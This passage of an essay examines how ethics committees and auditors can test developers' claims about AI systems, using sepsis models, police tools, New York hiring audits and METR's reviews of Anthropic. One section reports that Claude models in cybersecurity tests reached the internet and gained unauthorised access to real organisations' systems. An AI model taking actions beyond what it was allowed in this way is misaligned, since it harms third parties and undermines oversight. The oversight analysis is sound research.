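Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its board for much longer. The members included academics, technologists, community advocates and people with policing experience. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups. Axon agreed not to sell it at that time. This is one of the clearest public cases of a company giving up a product because its board saw a partly technical risk. Axon could have found other reasons to wait, but it published the board's advice and linked its decision to it.

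Three years later, a majority of the board advised Axon against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, the company announced that it would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The board had seen the danger and the company had overruled it, so more technical knowledge would not have changed the outcome. Axon seems to have paused because of public criticism and the threat of losing the board. But members can resign only once, and after that they no longer see what the company proposes.

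In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers on the street did not see the matches, which staff examined later. Axon described the trial as early research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led Axon's AI ethics board before resigning in 2022, objected that the trial was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert review.

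The trial may be consistent with the 2019 advice, which concerned the technology as it was then. Face recognition has improved considerably since, and a trial that hides its matches from officers is a reasonable way to test whether it has improved enough. But the original board had made reliability the condition for going ahead, and most of the people who set that condition were no longer there to judge whether Axon had met it.

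## Developers' claims compared with independent measurements

A board that makes reliability a condition, as Axon's did, needs a figure for it, which the developer usually supplies. Outsiders have published their own measurements of a few such systems, which give some idea of how far a committee can trust developers' figures.

### Sensitivity and the area under the curve

Suppose a model scores five patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two who go on to develop sepsis scored 8 and 3, and the three who don't scored 5, 2 and 1. If the hospital sends an alert for any score of 6 or more, the model catches one of the two cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises sensitivity to 100%, but the patient who scored 5 then sets off a false alert.

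The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Pairing each of the two sepsis patients with each of the other three makes six pairs. The sepsis patient has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 3 against 5), so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A model that scored patients at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

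A committee that sees only the AUC can't tell how many cases the hospital will miss, since the AUC of 0.83 in this example is consistent with a sensitivity of 50% or 100%. It also can't tell how many alerts will be wrong, because that depends on how common the condition is. If 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 18 patients correctly and 97 incorrectly.

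### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software. In 2018 Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the university tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Using only scores from before the onset of sepsis, the researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It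 identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group a hospital would most want it to find, but they made up just 7% of the sepsis cases.

Epic calculated its figures by identifying sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and treating the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. A committee that asked "What is the model's AUC?" would have received an honest answer but still expected the model to perform much better than it did for the Michigan patients.

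The timing of the scores mattered even more than the Michigan team had first measured. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input will raise the patient's score. The resulting alert is correct but gives the doctor no new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the model's performance three times, each time excluding more of the late scores.

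| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Under the strictest count, the model did slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may be because early scores rest on fewer test results and orders. But hospitals buy such a model to warn doctors about patients they haven't yet recognised as ill, and the last row comes closest to measuring that. All three rows describe the same model and patients, and a vendor could have quoted any of them truthfully.

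The model's performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the company's claim held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Committees would therefore be wrong to assume that vendors always exaggerate.

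Even so, a correct AUC left out much of what a hospital needed to know. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or send far more false alerts than it expected. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that gap, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

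Two other studies from 2026 show how much one model's AUC can change with choices that summaries rarely mention. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. It also depended on the mix of patients. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to rank as low-risk. Among emergency patients ill enough to be admitted, the AUC under the definition that gave 0.89 overall was 0.75.

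In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining the scores from a model that produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. At three hospitals near Boston, the AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24. In a simulation where staff muted a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their patients, and Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in a similar comparison at sites that had. The AUC based on highest scores was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69.

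Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### What vendors' documents contain

A committee can question a figure only if it has that figure. In March 2021, Lu, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford collected the information sheets for 12 of Epic's most widely used models, including the sepsis model. For *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), they listed 220 items that 15 published guidelines recommend reporting, and four reviewers checked each sheet against the list. The median sheet contained 39% of the items that applied to it.

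The sheets were good on basic facts. All 12 described the training data, the intended use and how the developers had validated the model, and all gave an AUC. They were much weaker on the facts that would have helped a hospital predict its own results:

- Five of the 12 gave the model's sensitivity.
- Four described a test on data from outside the development sites.
- Four broke performance down by subgroup.
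- None said how uncertain the performance figures were.

The sheets were probably somewhat less complete than the 39% figure suggests, because the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt. For example, they counted advice to contact a support representative about validation as a description of how to test the model in a new setting. But 39% also sounds harsh, given that no developer could reasonably complete the whole list and some of the missing items matter little. After seeing an early version of the study, Epic added measures of uncertainty and more detail about missing data to its sheets, so outside readers who knew what to look for improved the documents for every customer.

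FDA clearance doesn't guarantee detailed public information about a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Of these, 24% gave the device's sensitivity, 8.7% reported performance for separate groups of patients, and 4.5% described who was in the study. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries omit, but a hospital committee usually has only the public version. The share of devices with reporting on bias rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones, while the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 37% to 13%.

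Newer devices are only a little better documented. Fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 came with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition who test negative), and 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of commercial AI for radiology, found that validation studies often omit patients' age, sex and race, which makes it impossible to check for bias afterwards.

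US hospitals are about to lose one source of such information. Since January 2025, certified records software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, its known limits and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. ONC, the HHS office that oversees health software, cuts back the certification programme in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule eliminates these "model cards", according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026. Hospitals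 can still ask vendors for the same facts, as the Joint Commission's guidance encourages, but a committee that doesn't know to ask will be less likely to receive them.

### A police tool to predict violence

Hospitals can soon compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. A police force that predicts crimes two years ahead has to wait two years to make that comparison, so its ethics committee depends more on the developers' tests on old records.

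In England, an advisory committee with members from different fields reviews West Midlands Police's data projects, and the elected official who oversees the force publishes the minutes. At the committee's second formal meeting, in July 2019, members heard about a model for managing known offenders (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019). The committee also reviewed the National Data Analytics Solution, a project to build tools that several forces could use. The blog post *Report on Data Analytics Initiatives in West Midlands Police (WMP)* describes one of those tools, which would identify people likely to commit their first serious violent offence within 24 months.

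The developers first reported that the tool was correct for up to 75% of the people it rated high risk. They later found a coding error in how they had defined the training data and acknowledged that the real figure was significantly lower. Wired reported in August 2020 that the committee had unanimously rejected the tool in its existing form. Police never used it in operations.

The committee did its job once it had the corrected figure. But the developers found the error, and the members probably could not have found it by reading a description of the project. The original figure might have made them suspicious, because first offences of this kind are rare and rare events are hard to predict. In Wong and colleagues' study, even the newer sepsis model, which predicts only a few hours or days ahead and uses patients' blood tests, was right about at most 26% of the people it flagged. The comparison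 is rough, because a tool can achieve a high figure by flagging only a few extreme cases. Still, a criminologist with no training in machine learning could have asked how many such offences occur each year and how many people the tool would flag.

The minutes contain several signs that the committee engaged with the details. In a written exchange with the project team in March 2020, one member was unsure what input the team wanted on the violence tool and offered to put it in touch with people working in local authorities (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). That July, the force was interviewing for a new member who specialised in data analytics. At that month's meeting, the force's own analysts said they could not use reports of community tension to predict violence with any meaningful accuracy (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). Developers don't always oversell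 their work, and these analysts had little to gain by doing so.

Some useful questions were simple and required no knowledge of algorithms. In November 2021, members discussed the grades that police give to intelligence, and the presenter explained that nobody updates a grade once it is assigned. The minutes also record a member's worry that the police might identify a vulnerable person in the data and then fail to act (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2022). On another occasion, members were concerned that a model dealing with stalking and harassment could produce many false positives and negatives, and asked the team to come back after more work.

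The committee's members could question the people who had built or would use a tool, which most IRBs cannot do with a commercial model. Its December 2020 meeting included the force's data analysts, operational officers, Home Office officials and staff from the consulting firm Accenture (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2021).

A later case at the same force concerned whether anyone had used AI at all. The Jewish Chronicle reported that an ethics panel questioned the force about its use of AI a few weeks before an intelligence report cited a football match that never took place. The false reference came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the force used the report to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game in Birmingham in November 2025. Senior officers then told MPs that no AI had been used, an assurance that depended on their knowing what their staff had done. The chief constable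 apologised in January for the false statement.

### A simulation with a live connection

Experts can also give a false assurance, even when they have good reason to want it to be true. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tests whether its models can break into computer systems, and runs these tests without the safeguards in its public products. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

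In some runs that was untrue. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company had found the incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 test runs, and six of those runs were involved, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the cause was a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

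Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But people had made the statement about internet access, and it appears to have been a sincere mistake.

No ethics committee or questionnaire played any part in these incidents, so any lesson for committees is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. If a form had asked whether the test environment was isolated from the internet, Anthropic's staff would presumably have answered "yes" in good faith. A committee of security engineers reading that answer would have been no more able to spot the mistake than a non-technical committee, because finding it required testing the connection. The mistake was also easier to miss because one company was describing an environment that the other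 ran. Hospitals are in the same position when they fill in a form about a vendor's model.

### Questions a non-specialist could have asked

A lay member could have challenged each of these claims by asking how the developers, or the officials, knew.

| Claim | What was wrong | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The first Epic model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Epic identified sepsis from bills and timed its onset by when clinicians intervened | Of every 100 patients with sepsis, how many did the model flag before a doctor had started to treat them? |
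| The police tool was right about up to 75% of the people it flagged | A coding error affected the training data | Has anybody outside the team recalculated this figure from the original records? |
| The police had not used AI for the report | Staff had used Copilot | Whom did you ask, and did you check the records of what they used? |
| The test environment had no internet access | Another company had misconfigured it | Who tried to connect to the internet from inside it, and when? |

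The last two questions don't require a specialist. A committee member can understand the reply, and if nobody has done the check, a non-specialist can usually do it within a day.

A nurse would probably think of the question about sepsis, and she could understand the answer. Kamran and colleagues' results suggest that the answer at Michigan would have been about 20. Epic might not have had that number, and producing it would have taken an analyst with access to patient records. But a committee could have withheld approval until it received the number.

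The question about the police tool is weaker. If the answer had been "no", the members would have learned that the 75% was unconfirmed, but not that it was wrong. They would have needed someone with programming skills and access to police data to find that out. A reviewer who had repeated the calculation using the same faulty definition might also have answered "yes", so the question has to specify the original records.

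Asking for this kind of proof can delay the use of a better model when the developer's claim is true. An independent test would have confirmed Epic's figures for its second version, so a hospital that waited for one would have kept using the worse first version in the meantime.

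## Audits as an alternative or a supplement

A committee that wants proof of a developer's claim can ask for an audit, in which an outside party examines a system or its records against stated criteria. An audit could replace the committee's own reading of a questionnaire, or supply evidence that the questionnaire lacks. Its value depends a good deal on what the developer lets the auditor examine.

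### Documents, outputs and internal records

Suppose the developers of a model that reads chest scans state that it works equally well for patients of all ages.

In a document audit, the auditor compares what the developers have written with a published standard, as Lu and colleagues did with Epic's information sheets. The auditor may find that the test report has no results by age, or that two documents contradict each other. But if the documents are complete and consistent yet contain an error, the auditor will probably miss it, because the auditor, like the committee, is relying on the developers' self-report.

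In an output audit, the auditor runs the model on scans with known diagnoses, or collects its past results, and counts the mistakes in each age group. The clinical validation studies of Epic's sepsis models worked much the same way. An auditor can find a gap the developers never noticed, but only in the groups and situations the auditor thinks to test.

In a records audit, the auditor sees internal material such as training data, logs, error reports and staff messages, and may interview employees. The auditor could find overlap between the training and test data, or learn that the developers had measured a gap between age groups and left it out of their answers. Such concealment is hard to find any other way. But the developers have to open their files, and they usually want some control over what the auditor publishes.

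### What New York City's bias audit calculates

New York City has required output audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs, must have it independently audited for bias every year and post the results (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). They must also tell candidates about the tool, and the city can fine employers that don't comply.

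The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

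A lay reader can understand this ratio after a minute's explanation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum for it. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has still complied with Local Law 144, and can keep using the tool unless that breaks some other law.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group, given enough applicants. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

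An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a gap between men and women among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the ratio for women at that stage is 1% ÷ 9%, or 0.11.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In this hypothetical example, two employers use the same software:

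| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6, for women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5, for men |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | None (1 for both) |

Each employer has a large gap, but the gaps run in opposite directions, so the pooled audit shows no difference. A better output audit would calculate the ratio for each employer at the cut-off that employer uses. A committee could ask for that without knowing how to do the calculation.

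### How few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators look for these audits on employers' websites. Of 391 employers, 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates about a tool.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, because it applies only to tools that replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Outsiders who find no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. In the earlier example of developers who could prove their error rates, silence counted against a developer only because the committee knew that each one had a figure. Job applicants in New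 York don't know whether an employer has an audit to post.

Gerchick, Encarnación, Tanigawa-Lau and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and over a longer period, analysing all 116 bias audits they could find from the time the law took effect until early November 2024. They reported extensive difficulty finding the documents, archiving them and extracting information from them. An applicant who wants to compare two employers has little chance of doing so if researchers who study audits struggle to find and use these documents.

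New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller audited that enforcement for the two years to June 2025 and published the results in December. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They criticised how the department handled complaints and found some of its compliance reviews inaccurate.

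The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same set, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, also reports. If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught only about 6% of them. But some may be false alarms. For example, an employer that hasn't posted an audit may have no tool that the law covers. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is also when it's hardest for anyone to establish a violation from outside.

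The auditors also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These two facts support different explanations of the missed cases.

One explanation is that the department lacked expertise. Its staff protect consumers and workers, but they need some idea of what a piece of software does to decide whether it counts as an automated employment decision tool. The technology office might have recognised tools that the department's reviewers overlooked. If so, other bodies that judge AI systems without technical help may make similar mistakes.

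The other reading is that the reviewers had a structured instrument and didn't use it. Much of the law concerns things a lay person can check, such as whether an employer has posted an audit and a notice. With a workbook that made them check each requirement in turn, reviewers might have caught many of the 17 cases without help from engineers. On this reading, the case is mild evidence for structured questionnaires, or at least for using one that is already available.

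The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations because the department did neither. The city could test them fairly cheaply by having one group of staff review the same 32 companies again with the workbook, and another review them with the workbook and help from someone in the technology office. The second explanation seems somewhat more plausible for missing notices, and the first for tools that employers never disclosed.

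The department enforces a disclosure law on tools already in use and, unlike an ethics committee, doesn't decide whether a project's risks are acceptable before it goes ahead. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about committees, but it does show how many more problems a second review of the same organisations can find. The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to most of them, according to DCI Consulting.

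### Agencies that list their own AI tools

The Comptroller has found similar problems with the city's own use of AI. In a 2023 audit, the Comptroller concluded that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework", as City & State (2023) reported. Agencies were using AI without standard rules for using it responsibly.

The Comptroller's concerns in a 2026 report included the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A spokesman for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation replied that the office was reviewing the recommendations and that the latest annual list, published in March, contained a record number of algorithmic tools.

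A record number could reflect better reporting, or agencies buying more software, or both. Neither the city nor the public can tell from the list how many tools are missing. An auditor could estimate this by randomly sampling an agency's software purchases and checking whether each AI product is on the list. Most of this work is clerical, but someone has to recognise which products contain AI, and vendors don't always make that obvious.

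The same check would suit a hospital, where many AI tools never reach an ethics committee.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Audits of the most capable AI models deal with much harder questions than whether an employer has posted a document. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, has reviewed several of these reports, with different amounts of access.

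The first example is partly a document audit. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

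Anyone with the raw survey answers could have found the miscounted answer. Judging how far to trust such a survey took more experience, and METR drew on its own earlier research into how badly calibrated the answers tend to be. A document audit can also produce a false alarm. Here the argument was weak but the conclusion was probably right, and an auditor with no other evidence might have rejected the conclusion.

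Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several threats, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument on misalignment consists of eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. In one section, Claude itself reviews the assessment, which hardly counts as an outside opinion.

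*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's assessment of that argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

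The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a committee of machine-learning professors would have missed this if it had read only the public report.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish may find it harder to report serious problems.

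### More access, less to show

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and report their evidence and conclusions to the public. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

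METR published two results of deeper access on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only the agreement on low risk would miss this possible crossing, which might call for preparation now.

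The other result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

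Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be good, but outside readers have to take the auditor's word for much of the argument, just as a committee takes a developer's word for the answers on a form. The auditor is more credible than the developer because it has seen the records and has less to gain from a favourable result. Outsiders still can't easily check its judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two competent auditors could have read it differently.

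A committee reviewing ordinary products could use METR's arrangement. If a vendor insists on confidentiality, the contract could let the auditor state what the vendor withheld or redacted and whether the auditor's conclusion depends on that material. Lay members can understand such a statement and treat a long list of omissions as a reason to delay approval.

### Outside auditors for six companies

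On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor before the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also promised to announce by then how they will set up internal controls, partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review whether it has kept its promises.

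The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because auditors need criteria to audit against but may start work a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. The companies will also set those standards themselves, so a company could pass an audit by setting low ones.

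Cotra (2026) raised a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a few days before the companies signed the underlying accord in September. She considers third-party auditing valuable but worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

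This is a strong argument against treating a completed audit as a guarantee, but a weaker one against auditing now. METR's reviewers found a miscounted answer and signs of weak monitoring even without a settled method. Auditors can also check narrower claims with clear answers, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet. The objection is weaker for a typical hospital model, because methods for measuring missed diagnoses already exist.

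### What an audit costs and who pays

A records audit can take skilled people weeks or months, and few committees could require one for every project. An output audit is cheaper if the data already exist, as they usually do for a hiring tool with past applicants. But collecting enough scans with confirmed diagnoses to test a model on a rare disease may cost more than the software.

Occasional audits can still discourage false answers. Suppose a vendor saves $20,000 by claiming to have done a test that it skipped, and would lose a $400,000 contract if the hospital found out. If auditors check one vendor in 20 at random and catch every false answer, the expected loss from lying is also $20,000, so the lie no longer pays. If they catch only half of the false answers, the hospital has to check one vendor in ten for the same effect. Random audits do much less about sincere mistakes, because vendors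 have no reason to correct errors they don't know about, and auditors find those errors only in the products they examine.

In most of these schemes, the audited organisation chooses and pays its auditor. Employers in New York commission their own bias audits, and the six AI companies will hire their own auditors. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even without owning shares in the client. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate and should be financially and operationally independent of it, which would rule out some conflicts, but the company still chooses which evaluators to let in.

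There is good evidence from another field that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

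A group of hospitals could copy most of this design by charging vendors a fee, choosing the auditors itself and repeating a few of the tests. This would work best for output audits, where a second auditor can run the same model on the same cases. Checking a judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder, because nobody has a known correct answer to compare it with.

### Who reads the audit

An auditor does the technical work, but the committee still has to understand the result well enough to act on it. Members who see an impact ratio of 1 may approve a hiring tool that chooses people no better than chance. If the audit report is 100 pages long, they may read only the summary. A consultant could explain the report, or the committee could require the auditor to attend the meeting and answer questions.

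Committee members can ask some of the most useful questions without any training. They can ask which files the auditor requested but did not get, who could change the report before publication, and what result would have led the auditor to advise against the system. They can also ask what the conclusion depends on. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. A more capable model would undermine that reason, even if the company's safeguards stayed the same. A committee that understood this would approve only the version the auditors had examined, and require a new audit before anyone replaced it.

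## Staged approval: evidence from trials before full use

A committee that approves only one version of a system can also approve its use in stages, with each stage depending on evidence from the one before. The developers of a model that reads chest scans might first get permission to train it on old scans, then to run it on new patients' scans without showing doctors the results, and only then to let doctors use it.

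With staged approval, committee members decide what trial result would be good enough to continue, then compare the actual result with that condition. If they instead had to approve or refuse the whole plan at the start, they would have to predict from a written description whether the system will harm anyone. A lay member can't predict how many tumours a model will miss in patients over 70, but she can help decide how many would be too many and check whether the reported number is higher. Someone with technical training still has to judge whether the test was fair.

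### Three stages of review

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this approach for IRBs. Before development starts, researchers write down what the system will do, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions people may and may not make with its output. In one example, surgeons may plan operations on adults using a tool that outlines tumours, but nobody may use the tool in emergencies or for children. A lay member can understand those limits and notice when a later application goes beyond them.

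| Stage | What the system does | What the board examines | Evidence the team should have by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | Learns from existing data; nobody uses its output | Quality, representativeness and consent for the data; scientific design | A link between the data and the outcome of interest |
| 2. Validation | Produces output that people may rate but not act on | Accuracy, bias between groups, whether users understand the output, safeguards against real use | Results from diverse populations, a risk assessment, version records, usability reports |
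| 3. Real-world use | Influences real decisions within a study | Ways to override it, disclosure to participants, monitoring, a plan for switching it off | Performance reports by group, training materials, plans for monitoring and incidents after the study |

Approval covers only the current stage. Researchers can describe ambitious later aims in their application, but they need the IRB's approval again before pursuing them. The framework also limits what they may claim. After the first stage, they can say that a model found patterns in old cancer images, but not that it helps doctors diagnose cancer. After the third stage, the hospital or school decides whether to adopt the system, and the IRB's protections no longer apply.

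The framework specifies what evidence a board should request, but not how good the results must be. For example, monitoring plans must include thresholds at which the team would change or stop the system, but Eto and colleagues don't suggest any values.

At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted Eto and colleagues' framework, and the University of Washington based its guidance partly on an earlier version. Eto and colleagues refined the framework by presenting made-up cases to IRB staff and others, who said afterwards that they felt more confident reviewing AI studies. Eto and colleagues criticise the VA pilot for relying on reviewers' attitudes, but they don't show that their own framework changed decisions or protected participants either.

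### Checkpoints for hospital tools

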